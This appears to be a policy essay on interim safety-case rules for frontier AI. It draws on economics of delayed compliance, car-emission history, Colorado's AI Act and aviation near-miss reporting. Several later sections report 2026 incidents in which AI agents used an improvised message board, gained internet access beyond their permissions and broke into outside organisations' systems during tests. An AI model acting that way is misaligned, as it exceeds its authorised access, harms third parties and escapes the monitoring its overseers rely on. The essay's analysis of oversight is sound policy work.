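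Inspectors can check a rule like this even if nobody knows how to judge a safety case. It would also act as a penalty default, since most developers would rather keep choosing their own safeguards. The agency could apply the fallback early to any developer whose model crossed a dangerous capability threshold before the date. Sending that developer straight to the third stage wouldn't work, because the reviewers might not be ready to judge its case.

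The main drawback of the schedule is that for 18 months a developer could file a weak safety case and lawfully go ahead with the run. The agency would need the power, from the first day, to stop runs that pose the gravest dangers. If it used that power broadly, developers would stop admitting weaknesses in their filings, so the law should limit the power to a short list of dangers.

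## Whether interim status invites delay

A developer that expects the rules to change in 18 months may spend as little as possible on meeting the present ones. It may reason that it can't fully recover the money it spends on compliance, that the rule may change or lapse, and that if it waits, it will find out what happened to the rule before it has to pay. An authority that calls its rule provisional is saying that the rule may change, so critics worry that it is practically telling companies to wait.

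How much a company loses by complying early with an interim rule depends on whether what it paid for stays useful after the rule lapses. A second monitor still catches escapes, but a 300-page document in a format that only that rule required is worth very little.

### The price of waiting

Some invented numbers show when waiting pays. Suppose a safeguard costs 100 now. A company that waits finds out whether the rule survives, which happens with probability *p*. If it does, the company has to buy the safeguard after all, at a cost of 90 in today's money, and pay a penalty of 50 for being late. If the rule lapses, the company pays nothing. Waiting therefore costs 140*p* on average, and acting now is cheaper if

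100 < 140*p*, that is, if *p* exceeds about 0.71.

A company that puts the rule's chance of survival at 60% will wait, even though it thinks the rule will probably survive.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave the general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it invests. Suppose a company that never bought the safeguard would lose 200 if the rule survived. If it had to choose now or never, it would buy whenever *p* exceeded 0.5. At *p* = 0.6, never buying costs 120 on average, buying now costs 100, and waiting costs 84. The option to wait is therefore worth 16, which is why a company can hold off buying a safeguard that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

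The threshold moves a good deal with the penalty and with what happens to the early spending:

| Change to the example | Acting now is cheaper if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.71 |
| No penalty for being late | Never |
| The authority collects the penalty only half the time | 0.87 |
| The penalty is 100 | 0.53 |
| If the rule doesn't survive, a new one costing 90 replaces it, and half of the early spending counts towards it | 0.58 |

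If none of the early spending counted towards the new rule, both companies would pay 90 to comply with it, so the threshold would stay at 0.71. This means that whether the rule will change matters less to a company than whether its present work will count towards the new one.

Studies of real investment broadly support the theory. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion (2016) found that American companies invest less when uncertainty about government policy is high, and that the effect is stronger for companies whose investments are harder to reverse. Kira Fabrizio (2013) found that when states required utilities to buy renewable electricity, companies built less in response in states that had previously passed and then repealed an electricity reform. But Volker Hoffmann and colleagues (2009), who interviewed German power companies in the early years of the EU's carbon market, found several that invested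 despite the uncertainty, for example to secure a resource before their competitors did.

The example treats *p* as fixed, but in an industry with six companies, *p* partly depends on what they do. If most of them have complied, the authority can enforce the rule against the rest, and *p* might be 0.9. Waiting then costs 126, so each company acts. If most have waited, enforcement would halt nearly the whole industry, and *p* might be 0.4. Waiting then costs 56, so each company waits. Either outcome sustains itself, and the companies can reach the second without conspiring.

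### The ratchet

Companies may also hold back because good results can bring stricter rules. Economists call this the ratchet effect. They first studied it in Soviet factories, where a manager who exceeded the plan got a higher target the following year.

Martin Weitzman (1980) worked out how much of a reward the ratchet takes away. Suppose a company earns a bonus *b* for each unit by which it beats its target, and the authority then raises the next target by a share *λ* of the excess. One extra unit earns *b* this year, but with *λ* at one half it also makes next year's target half a unit higher, the following year's a quarter higher, and so on. At a discount rate of *r*, the extra unit is worth only

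*b* × *r*/(*r* + *λ*).

With *r* at 10%, the company keeps one-sixth of the bonus.

Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole (1985) added that the authority doesn't know how cheaply a company could do better. A company that finds compliance easy gains by performing like one that finds it hard, because a good first year would reveal that it could meet a stricter rule. The authority can get the company to show how well it can perform by paying generously for good performance at the start, or by promising to ignore what it learns. An experimentalist regulator can hardly make that promise, because it collects reports to revise the rule.

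A developer can even hide a good result without lying, by ending its tests early. If a monitor catches all of 300 informed attacks, the rule for zero failures supports a claim that it catches 99%. Catching another 2,700 without a miss would support a claim of 99.9%, but the agency would then know that 99.9% is achievable, and the developer would lose its margin of safety in case its next model was harder to monitor. The developer therefore has good reason to stop at 300, which keeps the agency from learning how good monitors can be.

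Competition seems to weaken the ratchet. In a laboratory experiment by Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval (2011), participants acting as workers held back effort when they expected high output to lead to harsher terms. The effect nearly vanished when firms had to compete for workers or workers for firms. The lead phase-down also suggests this, since refiners that had cut lead further than the limit required wanted it tightened to hurt their rivals.

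### Car emissions

The American car industry provides the best-documented case of delay. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 led to standards requiring new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models by 1976 (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). Nobody yet knew how to build such cars in large numbers. As the D.C. Circuit explained in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Congress meant to force carmakers to advance the technology, and let them ask for a single one-year suspension in case they failed despite good faith efforts.

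Carmakers asked the Environmental Protection Agency in 1972 to delay the final emission standards by a year, and the agency refused. In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the agency, which granted the delay in April and set interim standards that were stricter in California. Congress postponed the final standards again in 1974, and the agency did so in 1975. In 1977 Congress moved the date for hydrocarbons to 1980 and the date for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides to 1981. It also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0.

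There is evidence that carmakers delayed strategically. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of "hindering and delaying" pollution devices as far back as 1953, according to Time. The companies settled, so no court decided whether this was true. Honda's new engine later met the original 1975 standards in government tests while the American carmakers were still arguing that nobody could meet them. When critics objected that this proved nothing about big cars, Honda adapted a Chevrolet Impala, which also passed.

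But some of the difficulties were real. According to a White House (1975) fact sheet, hearings had established that the catalytic converter, the main device for meeting the standards, produced sulfuric acid. President Ford cited health risks when he proposed to keep the existing standards through 1981, and warned that federal rules on emissions and fuel economy could work against each other. By September the carmakers were bargaining over how long a delay they would get. *Meeting with Automotive Representatives on Emission Standards* (Gorog, 1975) records that the White House was meeting them to discuss how suspensions of two, three or five years would affect them.

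The judges in 1973 saw that relaxing a standard could hurt the company that moved first to meet it. Ford Motor Company seemed to have a technical lead. If another of the big three couldn't comply, the judges expected the government to relax the standard to what that company could manage, since no administration would shut down General Motors. Ford would then have spent money to meet a standard that no longer applied. This is the self-sustaining kind of waiting from the example above.

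Still, waiting did not defeat the standards. The interim limits were tight enough that most 1975 cars had catalytic converters, so a company that had done nothing would have struggled to comply. The full cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide came five or six years late, but Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970.

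During the same period, the highway safety agency set a July 1973 deadline for the same companies to provide automatic protection for people in the front seats, which in practice meant airbags. After many postponements and a withdrawal, the requirement began to apply with 1987 models. Lee and colleagues report David Gerard and Lester Lave's view that the environmental agency was more credible because, apart from the one-year suspension, it needed an Act of Congress for delays, whereas the highway agency could grant them itself. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation doesn't examine the technology itself. Airbags and catalysts may have posed different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who could grant a delay.

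### California's electric cars

In 1990 California's Air Resources Board required the large carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions. The *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004), the board's own account, records how the requirement changed:

| Decision | What large carmakers had to do |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Make 2% of their cars zero-emission from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003 |
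| 1996 | Only the 10% from 2003 |
| 1998 | The same, but some extremely clean conventional cars earned credits towards it |
| 2001 | 2% zero-emission, 2% advanced cars such as hybrids, 6% very clean conventional cars |
| 2003 | A restart in 2005, or an alternative under which the industry supplied 250 fuel cell cars by 2008 and used hybrids and similar cars for the rest of its zero-emission quota |

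This revision process was planned and kept to its schedule. The board reviewed the programme every two years to check its progress and hear from interested parties, and *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* (2006) traces the revisions to intense policy debates at these reviews. Each review gave carmakers another chance to ask for relief. They had won it twice by 2001, so it was reasonable for them to count on a third revision.

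Carmakers did use pressure by suing, and in June 2002 a federal judge barred California from enforcing the 2001 version for the next two model years, on the ground that it strayed into fuel economy, which federal law covers. The board says that carmakers placed more than 4,000 battery cars between 1998 and 2003 and that buyers asked for more. If so, the companies could probably have sold more. But the board had an interest in defending its programme, and placing 4,000 cars in six years is weak evidence of whether Californians would have bought the roughly 100,000 a year that the 10% target implied.

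The technical problems were also harder to solve than those with catalysts. Bedsworth and Taylor (2007) point out in *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program* that the cost and performance of battery cars had not improved. They credit the programme with thousands of extremely clean cars, though by very different means from those its creators intended. If the board had refused to revise its rule, it would have been demanding cars that companies couldn't yet build at a bearable price. Strategic delay by carmakers probably explains less here than in the early history of car emissions. But a carmaker that expected relief had less reason to improve its batteries, so the two explanations can't be fully separated.

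### Colorado's AI Act

Governor Jared Polis had misgivings when he signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024. The Act required companies to assess the AI systems they used for decisions on jobs, loans or housing. But it would not apply until 1 February 2026, and he told reporters that this left "ample time for any improvements" (The Colorado Sun, 2024).

An attempt to amend Colorado's AI law failed in the spring of 2025. Legislators seemed to reach a deal in a special session that August, but it collapsed overnight. They then voted to delay the law's start to 30 June 2026, by 48 to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate (The Colorado Sun, 2025). In April 2026 xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side. The state then agreed in court not to enforce the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In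 Flux* (2026). On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a narrower replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Even that date could change. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked in October for at least twelve more months after the final rules. The state adopted the rules in late November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI then had 28 days to ask for its injunction and that the ban on enforcement carries over to the new law.

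Companies that put off preparing for Colorado's AI law lost nothing legally by waiting. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) tells clients that a compliance programme built around impact assessments "is built for a statute that will never take effect". The defence for following the NIST framework is also gone. An impact-assessment programme may still be sound management.

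It is disputed whether companies delayed the law deliberately. Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the August bill, said that big technology companies refused any liability. The bill's author, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said the industry had decided overnight that it would rather return to the 2024 law than accept the compromise, according to Kiowa County Press. The industry considered the 2024 law unworkable, so this preference would be odd unless it expected that law to be weakened or delayed again, or the compromise contained something worse. Titone's remark suggests that the compromise may have contained liability terms the industry considered worse.

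The law also had defects. Technology groups complained from the beginning that its definitions were vague, and Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* gives estimates of $2.5 million to $6 million a year for the state's own costs. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported that Rodriguez later called the first version "pretty aggressive". Because the Act never applied, nobody learned which complaints were true, whereas California's board at least saw 4,000 cars on the road before it relented.

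An AI company deciding how seriously to take the next deadline will remember what happened in Colorado and the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules. Judging by Fabrizio's evidence, such a record also lowers *p* for later laws.

### Removing the reward for waiting

The most direct remedy is a promise that revisions will only make the rule stricter. In the example, everything the company spends now would then count later, so waiting would cost 140 and acting now would cost 100. But the promise would make the ratchet worse, because a company would know that whatever it reveals can only raise its burden. It would also stop the agency from correcting a requirement that proves useless. A better version would allow the required level of safety only to rise but let the methods change. The agency could replace the informed-attacker test with a better one, but for a stated period it would have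 to accept a monitor that had passed the old test, unless it found a danger.

Fixed dates help if nobody can easily move them, which was Gerard and Lave's point about Congress, but Colorado shows that a legislature can be quite willing to move them. The 1970 law had a more promising device, which allowed the EPA administrator to grant a suspension only if he found, among other things, that "all good faith efforts" had been made. An AI regulator could go further and postpone a deadline only for individual developers that show records of their failed attempts. A developer that had simply waited would then get no extension, so it would be no better off than one that had tried.

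Vague leniency is a poor substitute for interim status. Colorado's attorney general has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this offer doesn't bind later decisions and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. The objection is fair, whether or not the Chamber should get the extra year it wants. A developer that expects leniency may do nothing, while a more cautious competitor with the same information pays the full cost of complying.

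An authority can also reward companies that act early. California let carmakers bank credits for zero-emission cars they produced before the 2005 restart. The credits later helped a newcomer, Tesla, break up the waiting game. In early 2013 Tesla made its first quarterly profit, about $11 million, with the help of some $68 million from selling such credits to other carmakers. In the example, a credit worth 20 lowers the threshold for acting from 0.71 to 0.57 if the company keeps it whatever happens. If the credit disappears along with the rule, as the NIST defence did in Colorado, the threshold falls only to 0.63. For frontier AI, quicker review of the next safety case would be a suitable reward, but the credit shouldn't permit a less safe run later.

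### Comparison with rivals

In Andrei Shleifer's (1985) theory of yardstick competition, a regulator sets the price a monopoly may charge from the average costs of similar monopolies elsewhere, so it doesn't have to rely on what each company reveals about itself. A company that cuts its own costs keeps the savings, because its own costs don't affect the price it may charge.

For monitors, the scheme would set each developer's minimum at the average of the other five developers' results. Suppose the six monitors catch 99%, 98%, 97%, 96%, 95% and 90% of informed attacks. The best developer's minimum would be 95.2%, and the weakest developer's would be 97%. If the best developer improved to 99.9%, its own minimum would not change, but every rival's would rise by almost 0.2 points. The ratchet would therefore no longer penalize improvement, and a developer would even have a reason to show how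 well it could do.

Shleifer assumed that the companies were comparable and did not collude, and that the regulator was willing to let a company with high costs fail. The AI equivalent is a regulator willing to stop the weakest developer's runs. If all the developers held back together, the average would be low and they would all pass, so the authority also needs a fixed minimum. It needs a common test as well, so that the developers' figures can be compared.

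The car industry shows how awkward the rule against collusion can be. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement of the 1969 suit barred the big carmakers from sharing confidential emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. That should have made them better yardsticks for one another. But Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* reports that it also created an information vacuum, and the environmental agency had to hold hearings and make its own technical assessments to find out what was possible. Peer review of safety cases has the same tension, because reviewers want developers to learn from one another, but developers make better yardsticks if they can't coordinate. Most of both benefits would be preserved if developers sent test results to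 the authority and shared only flaws and remedies among themselves.

### Protecting candid reports

Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The system works partly because NASA has no power to punish anyone.

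This deals with the fear of punishment, but a developer with an excellent monitor fears a higher threshold. It would need a different promise, for instance that the authority won't use the developer's results to tighten that developer's requirements for a year. Carmakers accepted stricter standards in return for such a promise in the late 1990s, when they voluntarily joined a national low-emission programme that went beyond the federal standards of the day. Lee and colleagues report that they joined because the environmental agency offered regulatory stability and less conflict between federal and Californian rules.

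A year is a long time in frontier AI, so the promise not to tighten the rules for that long should lapse if a report reveals a serious danger. Developers would then worry about what counts as serious, and some would not report doubtful cases. Random audits could catch a few of these developers. An authority could also withdraw the protection from anyone who concealed a result, much as a penalty default withdraws the benefits of cooperation.

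### Earlier acceptance

Defenders of provisional rules can reply that people accept a rule more readily if they expect to be able to change it. In Colorado, there was talk of a veto in 2024, but Governor Polis signed the bill and gave its late start as his reason for feeling comfortable with it. He asked industry leaders and others to use the time to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). A similar bill in Connecticut failed that year, reportedly after its governor threatened a veto.

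Suppose a provisional safety case rule has an 80% chance of passing and a 50% chance of surviving until it applies, while a permanent one has a 30% chance of passing and a 90% chance of surviving. The provisional rule then has a 40% chance of taking effect and the permanent one 27%. On these invented figures, provisional status is worth the delays it causes, unless the rule that survives is much weaker than the one that passed, as it was in Colorado.

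The carmakers' choice in the 1990s suggests that companies and politicians want different things from a rule. Polis wanted room to change the law after he had signed it, whereas the carmakers accepted stricter limits in exchange for knowing what they would be. A legislature could offer both by allowing revisions only at stated intervals, except in an emergency. For frontier AI the intervals would have to be short, perhaps six months or a year, and a company that had just bought a second monitor would want to know that the monitor would still count after the next revision.

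## Whether revision can keep pace and learn before a serious accident

Even revising the rules every six months may be too slow for frontier AI, because the models change so quickly. A worse problem is that people can correct a rule after an accident only if they recover from the accident, and they might not recover from one involving a frontier model.

### How far models move between reviews

One measure of the speed of AI progress is how quickly the time horizon of models grows. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people typically need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since put the doubling time at about four months.

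The faster rate makes review periods of several years look very long. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, for example, British regulators required a safety case for each offshore installation, which companies update every five years, as Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen note in *Regulation under Uncertainty* (2015).

| Time between revisions | Example | Growth in horizon if it doubles every seven months | If it doubles every four months |
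|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Model Reports on the most capable models | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | Companies' safety frameworks under the Code | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | The Code itself | 11 times | 64 times |
| 5 years | British offshore safety cases | 380 times | 33,000 times |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure horizons come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work, so a horizon 64 times as long doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous. The measurements are also falling behind the models. In May 2026 METR began warning that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and by mid-August it had still added no new models to its chart. So nobody can confirm that the four-month rate still holds for the newest models.

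For a regulator, growth in capability matters when it breaks an assumption in the rule. The informed-attacker test assumes that the attacking model is about as capable as the agent in training. Suppose the rule names a particular attacker that can handle tasks that take a working day, and developers then train agents that can handle tasks that take a working week. If task length doubles every four months, that fivefold gap opens in about nine months, before regulators would notice it in a yearly review. A rule that required an attacker at least as capable as the agent would go out of date more slowly.

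Another reply is to let events trigger the review, as the Code already does for frameworks and Model Reports. Suppose an agency reviews its test whenever the horizon doubles, and needs two weeks to measure the horizon and three months to change the test. By the time the new test applies, the horizon is about 3.7 times what it was when the agency wrote the old one. With a yearly review and the same delays, that multiple would be about 15. If the law fixed the response in advance, such as a second monitor for every run, the agency could skip the three months and the multiple for the event-triggered review would fall to 2.2.

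But an event can trigger a revision only if somebody notices it. A trigger tied to METR's chart would have been useless in the summer of 2026, and one tied to incidents depends on a company recognising an incident and reporting it.

### Errors that nobody can correct

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to "trial without error", the demand that nobody use a technology until its supporters have shown it will do no harm. He argued that nobody can show this without trying the technology, because people discover most dangers by encountering small versions of them. A ban also gives up whatever protection the technology would have brought. Wildavsky therefore preferred to invest in the ability to recover from surprises, except where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it.

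In a 1980 argument against nuclear power, the philosopher Robert Goodin had already given the precautionary reply that learning by doing is acceptable only if the errors will be small and people can recognise and correct them quickly. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments likewise should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent serious or irreversible environmental damage.

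Wildavsky would recommend running many small trials, so that most errors stay small. AI developers do something like this when they test a model in a sandbox. But the July break-in began as such a test, so a developer can't always be sure that a small trial will stay small.

Some invented figures show how much learning can achieve. If six developers each start a run every two weeks, they start 156 a year. Suppose each run has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that nobody can correct:

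- If nobody learns anything, the chance of at least one such accident within five years is 54%.
- If experience halves the risk per run every year, the chance over all future years is 27%.
- If precautions also make the risk ten times lower at the start, it is 3%.

Learning keeps the total risk from growing without limit, but the total still depends largely on the starting risk. The example is also a favorable case for learning, since more capable models could raise the risk per run as fast as experience lowers it.

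### Near misses as evidence

Sabel and his co-authors offer an experimentalist way to learn before a catastrophe happens. In their scheme, companies first write down the hazards they foresee and how they will test their safeguards. The regulator assumes these plans are incomplete and requires companies to report failures that could have led to something worse. The companies must also trace the cause of each failure, warn others who may have the same problem, and update both current operations and the next design.

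The reporting matters because plans alone seem to lose their effect. Sabel and colleagues cite Lori Bennear's study of Massachusetts and 13 other states that made companies plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. Toxic releases fell by 30%, but the effect lasted only six years. The effect of requiring safety cases might fade in the same way if nobody had to report what happened afterwards.

Their main case is Norway's offshore oil industry. In May 2010 gas rose through a well to the Gullfaks C platform, and only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe. The communication failures behind it closely resembled those behind a near miss on the Snorre A platform in 2004. Norway had a respected regulator and strict liability for operators, yet the lesson of the 2004 near miss had not prevented the 2010 one.

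The industry did better when it studied many small events together. Since 1996 Norwegian companies have recorded gas leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second, the rate at which gas can easily build up to a dangerous level. A review of 33 leaks between 2008 and 2012 traced only 20% to faulty equipment and 60% to people working on the equipment. In most of the leaks caused by that work, someone had made the mistake during preparation, for example by relying on an out-of-date drawing, so stronger valves would not have prevented them.

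However, a regulator has to count the right near misses. BP's Texas City refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Personal injury rates track accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with explosions. An AI regulator that counted harmful answers to users could similarly misjudge the risk of a model escaping.

Estimating the risk of an accident from past cases requires deciding which of them resemble the next one. The Gulf of Mexico had about 50,000 offshore wells, but only 41 were high-pressure, high-temperature wells like the one that blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010. One blowout could suggest a rate of one in 50,000 or one in 41, depending on which wells are counted. A developer faces the same question when it cites thousands of uneventful runs with weaker models as evidence about a stronger one.

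### What pilots' reports can and can't do

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA (2021) notes that the crew told their employer, but the industry had no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

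The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which protects pilots who report their own mistakes, grew out of that crash. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the sender for details. They then remove everything that could identify the sender and eventually destroy the original. If the report describes a hazard, they send an anonymised alert to an organisation that can deal with it. Reports they analyse in full go into a public database.

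By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Many alerts lead to small fixes, such as a corrected chart or a clearer ground marking at Los Angeles airport. According to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, some reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential talk during critical parts of a flight.

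The reports can show that a hazard exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because a rise in reports may only mean that more people chose to report. NASA also has no power to correct anything itself.

The collision over Washington in January 2025 shows how much depends on the people who receive the data. An army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had already come close to each other 15,214 times in just over three years. In 85 of those events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart. The Daily Beast reports 944,179 commercial operations in that period, or about 62 for every such event.

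According to FlightGlobal, the board's chair said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration could have consulted at any time. But the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports that the agency had mostly examined events one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule. The board also heard that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made a facility look bad. A near-miss system for AI would therefore need someone with a duty to look for patterns across reports, and an authority required to respond to that person's warnings.

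### Who learned what in 2026

OpenAI had near misses of its own before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and the evaluations resumed, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board. The break-in began within a week, so OpenAI had about as long to act on its first warning as the airlines had in 1974.

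| Date in 2026 | Who learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | It observed an agent's behaviour |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators | They followed up a security alert and linked it to Hugging Face |
| By 21 July | The European Commission | OpenAI told it privately |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI announced its role |
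| By 30 July | The European Commission | Anthropic told it privately about its own incidents |
| 30 July | The public | Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| 5 August | Other developers | OpenAI described the message board at a security conference |
| 18 September | The public | Google announced that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test |

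The victim announced the July intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so the Commission can have had at most about a day's notice before the public. Other developers heard about the message board roughly ten weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw it.

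Anthropic's incidents had a more ordinary cause. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated tests with live internet access. This resembles the preparation mistakes behind many Norwegian leaks. Anadolu Agency reported that the affected tests went back to April. If Anthropic had noticed then and warned the others, OpenAI might have looked harder at its own tests in May. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's model guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of its test. So Google's incident also involved confusion about where the test ended, and a shared database might have revealed that pattern by August.

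The public record has gaps where a near-miss system most needs detail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own report, that the company had missed several warnings. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), whereas an aviation investigator would have chosen the period itself. The account of what went wrong in May and June therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's word.

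### What changed afterwards

Company rules changed fastest. By late August OpenAI required monitors to read its stronger models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation where those models use tools. The July tests had run without these monitors. Staff are now expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also set clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

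OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the investigation, so some of this success may be hindsight. The September incident, in which another agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, is a better test. OpenAI stopped the run and, according to the Press Trust of India, reported the matter within five days. One case doesn't establish a trend, but this is a large improvement on May, when warnings led to no action for weeks.

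The authorities' response is harder to attribute to learning. The AI Office sent its requests for information, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office gained 38 staff. But its enforcement powers were due in August anyway. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that one trade association called Europe's initial response "silence".

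The new reporting channels also leave a gap. Help Net Security explains that the public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. Whistleblowers and companies that build on a model have their own channels. A company in Hugging Face's position, broken into by someone else's agent, would have no obvious formal channel unless it also built on the model behind that agent.

Binding law changed least. American lawmakers proposed that developers be able to shut down their models in an emergency, but the main federal response was the voluntary White House Accord. An experimentalist would expect this order of events, since companies can revise a procedure in days. The companies could also undo most of the improvements just as quickly.

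### Telling learning from retreat

Anthropic had already shown that a company can weaken a safety rule when revising it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 weakened this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version also introduced regular Risk Reports and published safety roadmaps.

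The change has a reasonable defence. If several companies are closely matched, a pause by one may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. The 2023 promise also rested partly on a guess about how the industry would develop, and provisional rules are meant to be revised when such guesses turn out wrong.

But a rival's progress is not evidence that Anthropic's own safeguards are adequate. Looser rules can come from real learning, as when the Environmental Protection Agency relaxed some air quality standards after reviewing studies that could equally have led it to tighten them. When a rule is loosened, it is therefore useful to ask what finding would have made it stricter instead. In Anthropic's case, the deciding fact was how close its competitors were, which no safety test result could have changed.

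It also matters whether the replacement does the same job. Risk Reports help outsiders find weak arguments, as METR did in its review of the February report, but they can't stop a training run. The rewrite improved the reporting step of the experimentalist cycle but weakened the commitment that the reports were supposed to inform.

Later events complicate the verdict. Anthropic paused some training in August even though its old promise no longer bound it, and in September Dario Amodei argued for slowing frontier AI development as a whole. This suggests that the company still saw value in pauses but didn't want to be the only developer bound to make them. If so, a rule that applied to every developer would answer its objection, and a legislature could restore the old commitment as such a rule.

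A safety case regime could make it harder to pass off retreat as learning by setting different procedures for tightening and loosening rules. Urgent tightening could take effect at once. Before rules were loosened, the agency or company would publish its evidence for the change, and an independent evaluator would have 30 days to say whether that evidence is relevant to safety. The drawback is that strict rules would be easier to impose than to remove, which gives developers more reason to hide bad results. A short deadline for the evaluator would limit this problem, provided that the rules are loosened when the evidence is sound.
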